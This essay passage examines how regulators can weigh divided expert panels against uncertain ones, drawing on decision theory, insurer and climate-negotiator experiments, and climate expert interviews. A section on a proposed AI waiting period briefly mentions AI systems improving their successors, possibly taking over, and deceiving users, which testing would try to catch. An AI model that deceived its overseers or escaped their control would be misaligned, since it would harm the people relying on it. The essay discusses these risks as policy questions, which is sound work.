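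The simplest alternative is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. The regulator calculates each option's expected result under every expert's probability and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. In panel B, the worst is a loss of 49.5 with the rule and 91 without it, so the regulator adopts the rule. A regulator who follows the majority of experts rejects it, because at their probability of 1% the rule costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.5.

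Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a middle course in 2005, called smooth ambiguity aversion:

value of an option = Σ pₘ φ(EUₘ)

Here EUₘ is the option's expected utility according to expert m, pₘ is the weight the regulator gives that expert, and φ is a curve that makes bad results count for more. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as using the average probability. For a simple curve, we can square each expert's expected loss before averaging. In panel B, the average of the squares without the rule is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 91² = 829, which is as bad as a certain loss of 28.8. With the rule, it is as bad as a certain loss of 16.2. The rule's gain in panel B therefore rises from 1 to 12.6, while in panel A it stays at 1.

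A regulator can also try to minimize regret, the gap between the result of the chosen option and that of the best option in hindsight. In panel B, adopting the rule gives a regret of 3.5 if the nine are right, and rejecting it gives a regret of 41.5 if the tenth is right.

The methods differ greatly in how much the regulator should be willing to pay for the rule:

| Method | Highest acceptable cost, panel A | Highest acceptable cost, panel B |
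|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 5 | 0.5 |
| Use the average probability | 5 | 5 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared losses | 5 | 20.4 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 5 | 23 |
| Maxmin | 5 | 45.5 |

All five give the same result on panel A. On panel B their results differ by a factor of 91, and the regulator could not apply most of them without seeing the individual answers.

In decision theorist Brian Hill's approach, the probabilities a regulator uses depend on the stakes. The regulator holds nested sets of probabilities, with more confidence in the wider sets. For a minor decision they can rely on a narrow set, perhaps only the majority's 1%. For a high-stakes decision they need more confidence, so they use a wider set that includes the 91% and apply a method such as maxmin to it. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill have applied this approach to climate assessments, which already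 state how much confidence scientists have in each finding. The regulator still has to judge how much confidence the stakes require.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organization RAND, reverses the usual order by starting with a candidate policy. Analysts simulate the policy in a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They consider probabilities late, if at all, when officials ask whether the conditions that would make the policy fail are likely enough to worry about.

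RAND's recent work on AI strategy has a similar aim. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six strategies for the United States and recommend starting with "no-regret steps". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. A longer RAND paper, summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, argues for spending money now to keep options open, for example on tools for verifying possible agreements and on regulators' expertise. In panel B, a version of the safety rule that cost less than 0.5 would be a no-regret step, because even the nine would consider it worthwhile. The harder choices involve measures that cost more.

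Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap is your ignorance. One way of combining two experts' answers counts any conflict between them as ignorance. If the experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise certain there won't be one, the combined Belief is 3% and the Plausibility is 32%. If the rest of each answer is ignorance instead, the figures are 32% and 100%. Lohn concedes that these methods can give strange results, but the example shows that a regulator given only one probability can't know how much of the remainder is evidence against a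 catastrophe and how much is ignorance.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

The main theoretical complaint about ambiguity aversion is that it can make people abandon their own plans. For example, suppose a bet on Ellsberg's urn pays if the ball is yellow, and otherwise lets the bettor choose between red and black. A maxmin bettor plans to choose black, because "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time, while "red or yellow" might win only one third. The bettor then learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. Red now has at least a one in three chance of winning, while black might have none, so the bettor switches to red. A bettor who foresaw this would pay not to be told whether the ball was yellow.

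Someone who follows expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before a choice, but an ambiguity-averse regulator might refuse a free study. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this criticism in 2009. It is especially awkward for a regulator, because learning is the best reason to report disagreement separately from uncertainty.

Defenders have three replies. First, a person who sees the problem coming can commit to the original plan, as agencies do when they write the conditions for a later decision into a rule. Second, the formula can be changed. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published a version in 2009 that evaluates the future one step at a time, using the beliefs the person will hold at each step. It is consistent over time, but it makes the value of a plan depend on when the ambiguity goes away. Third, consistency with Savage's axioms is too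 strict a requirement when information is poor, an argument that Millner and colleagues find convincing.

If the regulator doesn't know which expert to believe, it is unclear where a precise weight pₘ for each expert would come from, and putting weights on the weights leads to an endless regress. Maxmin needs no weights, but under it the most extreme expert alone determines the choice, even if a thousand experts put the probability at 1% and only one puts it at 91%.

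That is a serious weakness if extreme answers are hard to check. The online essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a record of past forecasts can't show whether someone systematically overestimates very rare events, because it would need to contain an enormous number of forecasts. The essay also argues that governments must be able to explain restrictions to the people those restrictions burden, and that a probability without reasons doesn't do this. This objection also applies to the average. It suggests that a regulator should ask the tenth expert for reasons before deciding how much weight to give the 91%.

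### Twenty estimates of the same climate number

Climate policy provides a worked example with real estimates. Heal and Millner (2015) say that climate scientists routinely describe what they know with a set of probability distributions, because each one depends on a model and there are few opportunities to find out which model is best. Millner and colleagues took 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles, from a collection by the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen and colleagues. The studies used different models, data and statistical methods, and many of their results are inconsistent. The width of each distribution is the uncertainty within one study, and the differences between the distributions are the disagreement.

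Millner and colleagues gave the 20 distributions equal weight and ran them through DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. They compared business as usual with limiting carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million, twice the preindustrial level, or to 420. For each option, they calculated the constant level of consumption per person that would be just as good, and they measured a policy's value by how much it raised that level above business as usual. They then raised ambiguity aversion from 0, where only the average distribution matters, to 50. Their representative value was 10, based on experiments with bets.

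Under the model's standard assumptions, ambiguity aversion had a small effect. As it rose from 0 to 50, the gain from the stricter limit rose from about 0.09% to 0.25% of consumption, and the gain from the looser limit rose from 0.63% to 0.76%. The relationship was nearly linear, so at the representative value of 10 the gains would be about 0.12% and 0.66%.

The results changed when they assumed worse damage at high temperatures. The standard version of DICE puts the damage from 5°C of warming at 6.5% of world output, while an alternative from the economist Martin Weitzman puts it at 25%. Under Weitzman's assumption, the gain from the 560 limit reached tens of percent of consumption, and ambiguity aversion raised that gain substantially except at one level of risk aversion, where it has no effect. So disagreement about climate sensitivity mattered a great deal only if very high values would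 be disastrous. The study left out disagreement about the damage itself, although the damage assumption affected the results more than the attitude to ambiguity did.

A later study, which AlphaGalileo's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* summarizes, calculated the best policy directly and found that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raised the optimal cut in emissions from about 51% to 57%. Limiting regret also favors stronger action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a policy chosen this way cuts emissions faster than one based on the average of the models, because cutting too little can cause much greater regret than cutting too much. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) extends the regret method to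 disagreement about values. Economists who dispute how fast to cut emissions often differ mainly on how much weight future generations deserve.

Millner and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion favors whichever policy narrows the gap between the results that rival models predict, so it does not always favor precaution. In panel B, the safety rule reduces the gap between the experts' expected losses from 90 to 45. A rule that worked only if the nine were right would widen the gap to 90.5, so ambiguity aversion would count against that rule. Cutting emissions probably narrows the gap, because people know more about the costs of cutting than about the damage it prevents. It is less clear that slowing AI development would do so, since experts also disagree about what a slowdown would cost.

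### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A unanimous recommendation can also conceal disagreement, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. Suppose two countries want to go to war with each other. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, values victory at 10 and defeat at –10, and expects to spend 3 on fighting. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 10 – 0.2 × 10 – 3 = 3. But they can't both have an 80% chance. An outsider who averages their beliefs gives each a 50% chance and expects each to lose 3.

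Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, by which society should prefer an option if all its members do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle doesn't distinguish people who agree for the same reasons from people whose reasons conflict. Mongin proved in 1995 that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values generally can't respect every unanimous preference and still choose by one consistent set of probabilities and values, unless it adopts one member's views.

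Averaging can also favor a rule that every expert would reject. Suppose one expert thinks a disaster is 90% likely but that the rule would prevent only 2% of the risk, because the measure is too small for the danger. Another thinks a disaster is only 2% likely but that the rule would prevent 90% of the risk. Both expect the rule to prevent a loss of 1.8, less than its cost of 4. A regulator who averages the two estimates separately gets a 46% chance of disaster and a rule that prevents 46% of the risk. The rule then appears to prevent a loss of about 21, so the regulator adopts it.

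Averaging each expert's overall conclusion avoids the mistake and gives 1.8. In general, if the experts want the same things and the regulator averages complete scenarios, the average can't overturn a unanimous verdict. Anyone who asks experts about risk and effectiveness separately should therefore keep each expert's answers together until the last step.

### A waiting period for stronger AI models

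In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors so fast that people lose track of what is happening. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those 14 days, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

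Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, because it depends on what developers and governments do. A regulator therefore needs two estimates from each expert: the chance of disaster with the wait and the chance without it. An expert who already expects companies to be careful will give a lower figure for both.

People who expect AI to take over AI research soon, and think this very dangerous, mostly consider the wait too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from the group's model that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day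 wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

Lifland supports the wait as a first step but would prefer to pause AI research and seek an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add up to only 84 days even if it applied to six more generations of models, and argues that a company in Anthropic's position should consider stopping altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6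 to 12 months. On these views, the benefit of a wait depends heavily on whether it leads to a longer pause or replaces one.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slower progress would give work on preventing risks time to keep up. By this reasoning, a short wait is useful if each new model has faults that people can find and fix in weeks.

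Other people think the danger is small or far off. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many of them expect AI to match human thinkers soon but to change the physical world slowly. If they are right, waiting 60 days per model prevents little harm. The wait may also have only small drawbacks, mainly slower products and more power for the agency. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have had "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

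Some members of all these camps could vote for the same law. A worried expert might back it as practice for a longer pause, Amodei backs it as an alternative to one, and someone who doubts the danger might accept it as an easy way to avoid stricter rules. Mongin warned about this kind of agreement. The camps would probably disagree as soon as the agency had to decide whether to lengthen the wait. A regulator could also make the opposite error by averaging experts' answers. An expert who thinks safety needs years of extra time and one who thinks it needs none might both see little point in 90 days, but the average of their answers could easily be a moderate wait.

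The wait also gives evaluators time to learn, and the worked example applies most directly here. They could test whether the new model deceives its users or misbehaves during long tasks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed version of the idea, in which the wait would start when a company registers a model's exact weights with an auditor. It would last perhaps 10 days at first and might grow to 90, because stronger models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together.

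Such tests are useful only if their results can change what happens next. Amodei's plan would also let the government respond to a bad result by blocking training runs and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

Two or three months of tests would settle some disagreements and teach the agency a good deal about one model, and it could learn more with each new one. That is probably too short to find out whether AI will change the physical world within a few years, or whether anyone can make a superintelligent system safe, the questions that divide the camps most. Lifland does not expect the second to be settled with high confidence even in a year or two. In terms of panel B, the wait would be a study that often fails to show which expert is right, and the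 80% and 55% examples show how quickly such a study loses its value.

If other countries don't wait, the delay lets them gain on US companies. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the 126-day estimate is right and Chinese developers carried on as before, a 60-day wait could use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The camps also disagree about whether this is a reason to reject the wait or to seek an agreement with China.

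## Experiments on how people respond to conflicting and to vague advice

Decision theorists disagree about whether a regulator should treat a divided panel differently from an unsure one. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do. Participants hear from two advisers, whose lowest and highest figures stay the same across two versions of the experiment. In the first version, which has only between-expert disagreement, one adviser puts the chance of success at 25% and the other at 75%. In the second, which has only within-expert uncertainty, both say the chance is somewhere between 25% and 75%. Someone who goes by the average would use 50% in both.

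### Conflict aversion

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two advisers who agreed on a vague answer to two equally believable advisers who contradicted each other. Participants also thought the conflicting advisers were less credible. But in two of the studies, when the outcome at stake was bad, participants split almost evenly between the two kinds of advice. This limits how far the result applies to regulators who want advice about disasters.

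People's response to conflicting advice also depends on whether they compare it directly with vague advice. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants first chose between a small sure payment and a larger uncertain one. They responded in the same way whether the odds of the uncertain payment came from conflicting sources or from a vague range. When they chose directly between two gambles that differed only in this respect, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. The proposed explanation is that people who see only the conflicting estimates turn them into a range.

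A regulator usually gets advice from one panel and has no vaguer advice to compare it with, so conflict aversion may be weak in practice. But a regulator who combines two experts' estimates of 25% and 75% into "25% to 75%" leaves out the fact that neither expert believes 50%.

Experts can also hide a conflict behind vague words. At a conference in June 2026, covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two experts who mean 20% and 80% could both sign a report that uses the phrase, and readers would think they agreed. If open conflict makes experts look less credible, they have a motive to write this way.

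### What insurers charged

Insurance premiums measure, in money, how much people dislike a risk. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports an online experiment with 80 people who worked for US insurance companies, nearly two thirds of them actuaries. Participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes and paying $100,000 for each one severely damaged in a disaster. In the scenario, two modeling firms they usually worked with had estimated the yearly chance of such damage.

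In one scenario, both firms said 1%. In another, both said that a precise figure was difficult but agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant saw all three scenarios, one each for fire, flood and hurricane, and stated the lowest one-year premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
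|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three, average | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high prices.)

On average, insurers charged 25% more when the firms gave the same range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. The gap between the 25% and 30% increases was small enough to be due to chance. Laure Cabantous's earlier study of French actuaries, published in 2007, had pointed to conflict aversion.

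Part of the extra charge is arithmetic. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would expect to pay out $1,250 per home instead of $1,000. The average premium was 28% above the expected loss when both firms said 1%, 28% above it for the shared range and 33% above it for the contradiction. (The researchers made a similar check and still found an extra charge, but they subtracted $1,125, which seems to be a slip for $1,250.) The medians are more consistent with a dislike of uncertainty, since the median premium equalled the expected loss when the firms agreed on 1% but was 20% above it for the shared range and 54% above it for the contradiction. So insurers may well charge more for uncertainty, and more again for conflict, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whether one compares averages or medians.

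Results also differed by hazard. For floods and hurricanes, insurers charged 8.5% and 13.9% more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a range, though either gap could be due to chance. For fires, insurers charged 8.3% less when experts disagreed, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They charged 29.4% less for fire contracts that fixed the yearly price for 20 years.

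Cabantous and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the two firms. For fire, all of them considered the firms competent when both said 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. The share who thought at least one firm had done its work badly rose from 15% to 44%. Yet these insurers charged less when the firms disagreed than when they gave a range, so distrust of the advisers did not simply lead to higher prices.

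For hurricanes, disagreement hardly changed these opinions. About half of the participants found it unusual for two firms to agree on exactly 1%, and only a third found a shared range unusual. The researchers suggest that insurers have plenty of data on house fires and so expect competent firms to agree, while hurricane estimates depend on the choice of climate model. If this is right, open disagreement should damage the credibility of experts on AI catastrophe less than that of experts on house fires, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes.

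Precise agreement can also mislead people about how hard a risk is to estimate. All participants judged the same kind of estimate, but only 8% thought it was very difficult to make when both firms put the chance of flood damage at 1%. The share was 85% when both firms gave a range and 100% when they contradicted each other.

The study has considerable limits. The premiums were hypothetical, and the response rate is unknown because trade associations announced the survey to their members. The scenarios also differed in more than the source of the range, since the firms sounded confident when they disagreed and admitted difficulty when they gave a range. The contradiction was mild, as the firms' estimates differed by a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 91 in panel B.

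### When one expert is certain

Some people prefer conflicting advice to vague advice. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) asked 61 engineering students in Paris what sure loss would be as bad as an imagined risk of losing €1,000. Two experts described the risk. When both put it at 10%, the average answer was €146. When both put it between 0% and 20%, the average was €221, more than the €200 expected loss at a 20% risk. When one expert said 0% and the other 20%, the average was €102.

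The researchers then estimated which known risk each student would have found equally bad. On average, a shared range of 0% to 20% was as bad as a known risk of 19%, while the conflict between 0% and 20% was as bad as a known risk of only 6%. Among 61 students in Rotterdam, the range was again worse than its midpoint, equivalent to a known risk of 16%, and the conflict was about as bad as a known risk of 10%.

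Baillon and colleagues think that the expert who says 0% gets extra weight for sounding certain. They found some direct support for this in Rotterdam, where students estimated the chance of a loss themselves. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average estimate was 91%, slightly above the midpoint. The explanation remains tentative because the shift was small and the payments did not depend on the choices. If it is right, it would give experts a reason to overstate how sure they are. On an AI panel, someone who says that a disaster is impossible might sway readers more than someone who puts the chance at 1%, even if both have seen the same evidence.

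This result and the insurer study may be compatible. In the insurer study, neither firm claimed to be certain, and 0.5% and 2% are both small but possible risks. In the student experiment, one expert ruled the loss out. A conflict of this kind gives readers a reassuring answer that a shared range does not.

### Officials at the Paris climate conference

Most experiments on conflicting advice use students, but two research projects recruited participants at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people from 49 countries. Of the 80, 43 were negotiators and the rest were mainly researchers and representatives of non-governmental organizations.

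Participants bet on the color of a ball from one of two urns, for a prize of €50. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. The other was one of three types. The first held 100 balls in an unknown mix. For the second, one expert said that all the balls were red, and another with an equally good record said they were all black. For the third, a coin flip decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. Because participants could choose their color, someone with no reason to favor either color or either expert had an even chance of winning with every urn.

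| Alternative to the known urn | Preferred the known urn | No preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Two contradictory experts | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Coin flip | 24 | 41 | 15 |

About half of the officials avoided the urn that the experts disagreed about, and slightly more avoided the urn with the unknown mix. Far fewer avoided the urn whose contents depended on a coin flip, although its balls were also either all red or all black. So the officials seem to dislike not knowing the probabilities, whether the cause is ignorance or expert disagreement. Most theories of ambiguity aversion would predict this.

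In a similar experiment with 189 students, 62% avoided the contradictory experts, compared with 51% of the officials. The officials were less averse to conflict, but the stakes and the way of paying participants also differed, and only 1 in 50 officials played for real money. The choices show only which urn people preferred, not how much they would have paid to avoid the other. Nobody chose directly between the contradictory experts and the unknown mix, so the experiment can't show conflict aversion in Smithson's sense.

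In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 people at the conference, about half of them negotiators, for the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or above 4°C if countries kept their pledges. They then showed each person a path for future emissions and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked again.

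Everyone saw the same forecasts in one of three formats. The simplest showed the average and a box that held the middle 90% of the models' estimates. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the last added a dot for every model. The overall range was the same, but the last format showed how closely the individual models agreed.

Officials' answers moved toward the models' forecasts most often when the chart plotted every model. The researchers checked, for each of the four warming ranges, whether a person's second answer was closer to the forecasts than the first. Compared with the plain box, the full set of dots raised the chance of this by an estimated 0.12 to 0.19, which probably means 12 to 19 percentage points, though the paper doesn't say so. Adding only the outlying models made practically no difference.

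The effect is weaker than it first looks. It disappeared when the researchers measured how far each person's answers were from the models' across all four ranges together, and the full set of dots did no better than the other formats for warming above 4°C. The format also made no significant difference among 113 business students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation, so a designer who tested the chart only on students would have concluded that the dots did not help.

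Officials relied mostly on their earlier opinions, whatever the format. About 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved toward them and 18% did not move. Negotiators changed their opinions less than other participants, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. The questions were also hard to answer. Only 18% of the officials gave first answers that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

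Bosetti and colleagues count a move toward the models' estimates as an improvement. But climate models can share errors, just as experts can, so the range of their estimates may be narrower than the real uncertainty. An official could sensibly give some extra probability to outcomes outside that range, but would look stubborn on this measure.

### What readers infer from open disagreement

Members of the public may think experts disagree because the experts are incompetent, because money or ideology has biased them, or because the question is hard. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 US adults about 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and terrorism. Participants rated how much they thought experts disagreed about each forecast, how competent and biased the experts were, and how complex and random the events were.

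People who scored lower on tests of reasoning and numeracy, and people who said they knew little about a subject, saw more disagreement where they thought the experts were less competent. People who said they knew more about a subject saw more disagreement where they thought the experts were biased. Only people with higher test scores connected disagreement with complexity and randomness, and they connected it about as strongly with bias.

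These are correlations between ratings, and the participants did not see any experts disagree. Distrust of economists may lead people to assume that they disagree a lot, rather than result from that assumption. Still, the pattern suggests that if readers are told only that "experts disagree", many will explain it in a way that reflects badly on the experts. The insurers, whose work involved risk, did much the same when the firms disagreed about fires. If the experts disagree because they rely on different models, a briefing can include that explanation.

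A range from a single source seems to do less harm. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how people respond to seeing the uncertainty around a figure. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, stating the uncertainty in numbers made people less confident in the figure, as it should, but did not make them lose trust in its source. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that presenting uncertain estimates as exact may backfire if people later feel misled.

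Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) write in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* that a growing body of research supports the view that openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility. It was unclear whether this would hold for COVID-19 figures, so they ran a further international experiment with 10,519 people.

This evidence is about ranges, so it can't settle whether people would trust a panel that showed its members contradicting one another. Smithson's participants thought less of conflicting advisers than of vague ones. But the climate officials rated the forecasts about equally credible in all three formats, at 4.6 out of 7 for the plain box and 4.8 for the chart with every model, and found that chart slightly more informative. It may matter that the dots stood for models, because readers are less likely to suspect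 models of ideology or self-interest than they are to suspect people.

### Does disagreement paralyze decision-makers?

A common worry is that officials will use expert disagreement as a reason to do nothing. The experiment could not test this directly because the insurers had to set a price, but they did rate their confidence in it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged 3.55 when the firms agreed on 1%, 3.11 when the firms gave the same range and 3.16 when the firms contradicted each other. Uncertainty made the insurers less confident, but disagreement lowered their confidence no more than a shared range did.

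In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people from a representative sample of the Spanish population play a game closer to collective action, in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. Players knew the probabilities involved in one version but not in the other. The researchers' model, in which people prepare for the worst case, predicted higher contributions when the probabilities were unknown. On average, though, contributions were the same, so in this game uncertainty about the odds did not make people give up or become more careful. The game had no experts who disagreed, so it tests the worry only in part.

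Officials in Paris also showed no sign of ignoring the forecasts when they could see every model's estimate, and if anything used them a little more. But they stated probabilities rather than choosing a policy, and nobody asked whether they would rather wait.

At the June 2026 conference, Ezra Karger, director of research at the Forecasting Research Institute, said researchers should start with questions that policymakers care about. For a regulator, one such question is whether to adopt a rule now or wait for a study. An experiment could offer officials this choice for both panel A and panel B, with a penalty for waiting. A study of which expert is right can help only in panel B, so an official who waited in panel B but not in panel A would be using the disagreement well.

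## Interviews with climate scientists, reported one by one or averaged

Researchers have interviewed climate scientists about their uncertainty since the 1990s and have reported the answers in two ways. Granger Morgan and David Keith printed every scientist's probability distribution side by side. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues combined the distributions into a single curve for sea-level rise. The two approaches give a policymaker different information, even when the interviews are equally careful.

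### How an interview works

Organizers first choose the experts. For two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London, Bamber's team looked for active ice-sheet researchers. They tried to balance age, gender and specialty, and to avoid inviting several from the same research group. They invited 31 people, and 22 came. Bamber and colleagues write in the supplement to their study that a panel needs about six experts, and that going beyond 20 improves the combined answer very little. If the organizers plan to report the answers one by one, they also need someone from each serious school of thought, however small.

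Most people give ranges that are too narrow, so a good interviewer starts by explaining this and then asks for the extremes before the middle. An expert who starts with a best guess of 3°C tends to stay close to it when choosing the limits. On the form at the 2018 workshops, experts gave the 5th percentile, then the 95th, then the median. In a one-to-one interview, the interviewer can also ask the expert to suppose that the true value turned out to be above their upper limit and explain how that could have happened. Experts who can think of an explanation often widen their range. The interviewer then fills in the points between, plots the whole distribution and checks that the expert accepts it.

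CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, argues that separate interviews can record the full range of views, because social pressure in a group may limit discussion of extreme ones. Bamber's team had its experts discuss the questions together to clear up misunderstandings, but write their answers privately. On the second day the team showed them preliminary combined results, and few changed their answers.

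Some misunderstandings remained. One expert had defined the physical processes differently from the questionnaire and another had misread the baseline, so the team left both out of the analysis. If nobody had noticed, their answers would have looked like disagreement about ice.

Reporting a distribution for each expert may also suggest more knowledge than the expert has. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues asked climate scientists to choose between bets on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A sizable minority chose in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain, like people who avoid betting on the unknown colors in Ellsberg's urn. Even a carefully drawn distribution leaves out some of these scientists' uncertainty.

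### Sixteen scientists on one chart

Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists for *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (1995). They charted each scientist's probability distribution for climate sensitivity separately, so readers could see how uncertain each scientist was and how much they disagreed with one another.

Fifteen of the 16 scientists gave wide, overlapping ranges centered within the 1.5 to 4.5°C that official assessments then used. The other expected less than 1°C and was far more certain. The middle half of that scientist's distribution lay entirely below the middle half of everyone else's.

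Averaging the answers would have hidden this almost completely. Suppose, in round numbers, that 15 scientists each give a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1.2°C, and that one gives a mean of 0.4°C and a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The pooled distribution has a mean of 2.8°C and a standard deviation of 1.3°C, close to what each of the 15 gave. A reader of the pooled figures would not learn that one scientist had a different account of how the climate works.

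The scientists agreed more about climate sensitivity than about the other quantities in the interviews. Morgan and Keith found more disagreement about those other quantities than official summaries of the science usually conveyed.

Later interviews found a split closer to the one in panel B. Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) asked 12 scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. All 12 expected it to weaken as greenhouse gases increased. But when they assumed 4°C of warming by 2100, eight put the chance of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40%. Averaging their estimates would have given a moderate probability of collapse, although some of the scientists thought the chance negligible.

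*Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing* (Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 14 scientists about three scenarios of how strongly human activity would heat the planet. Even for a moderate increase in heating by 2050, the scientists' median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and the middle halves of some of their distributions did not overlap. This will sometimes happen even with two well-calibrated experts, because the middle half of each one's distribution misses the true value half the time. A gap between two experts' 90% ranges would be much stronger evidence that they contradict each other.

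Ten of the 14 scientists put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C at more than 17%, which was roughly the chance implied by the official assessment of the time. All 14 named the effect of clouds as the largest source of their own uncertainty about future warming. That agreement on what to study is useful to research funders, even though the scientists disagreed about the amount of warming. Most of them expected 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

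### Keith's case against combining

In a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, Keith argued that the answer depends on why the experts differ. If they share a model of the world but read the evidence a little differently, their errors partly cancel and an average is sensible. If they hold rival models, at most one model is right, and the average may match none of their views. The disagreement is then the main finding of the interviews, and averaging removes it.

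Keith also objected that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Averaging the experts' forecasts with equal weights uses the share as that probability. Suppose a city plans a sea wall and asks 20 experts how far the sea will rise. Eighteen think the ice is stable and expect 40 cm, two think it can collapse and expect 160 cm, and each gives a standard deviation of 10 cm. The 95th percentile of the pooled distribution is 160 cm. If the organizers then invite 30 more people who think the ice is stable, the 95th percentile falls to about 63 cm. A city that builds for the 95th percentile would then build a much lower wall, even though nobody had learned anything new about the ice.

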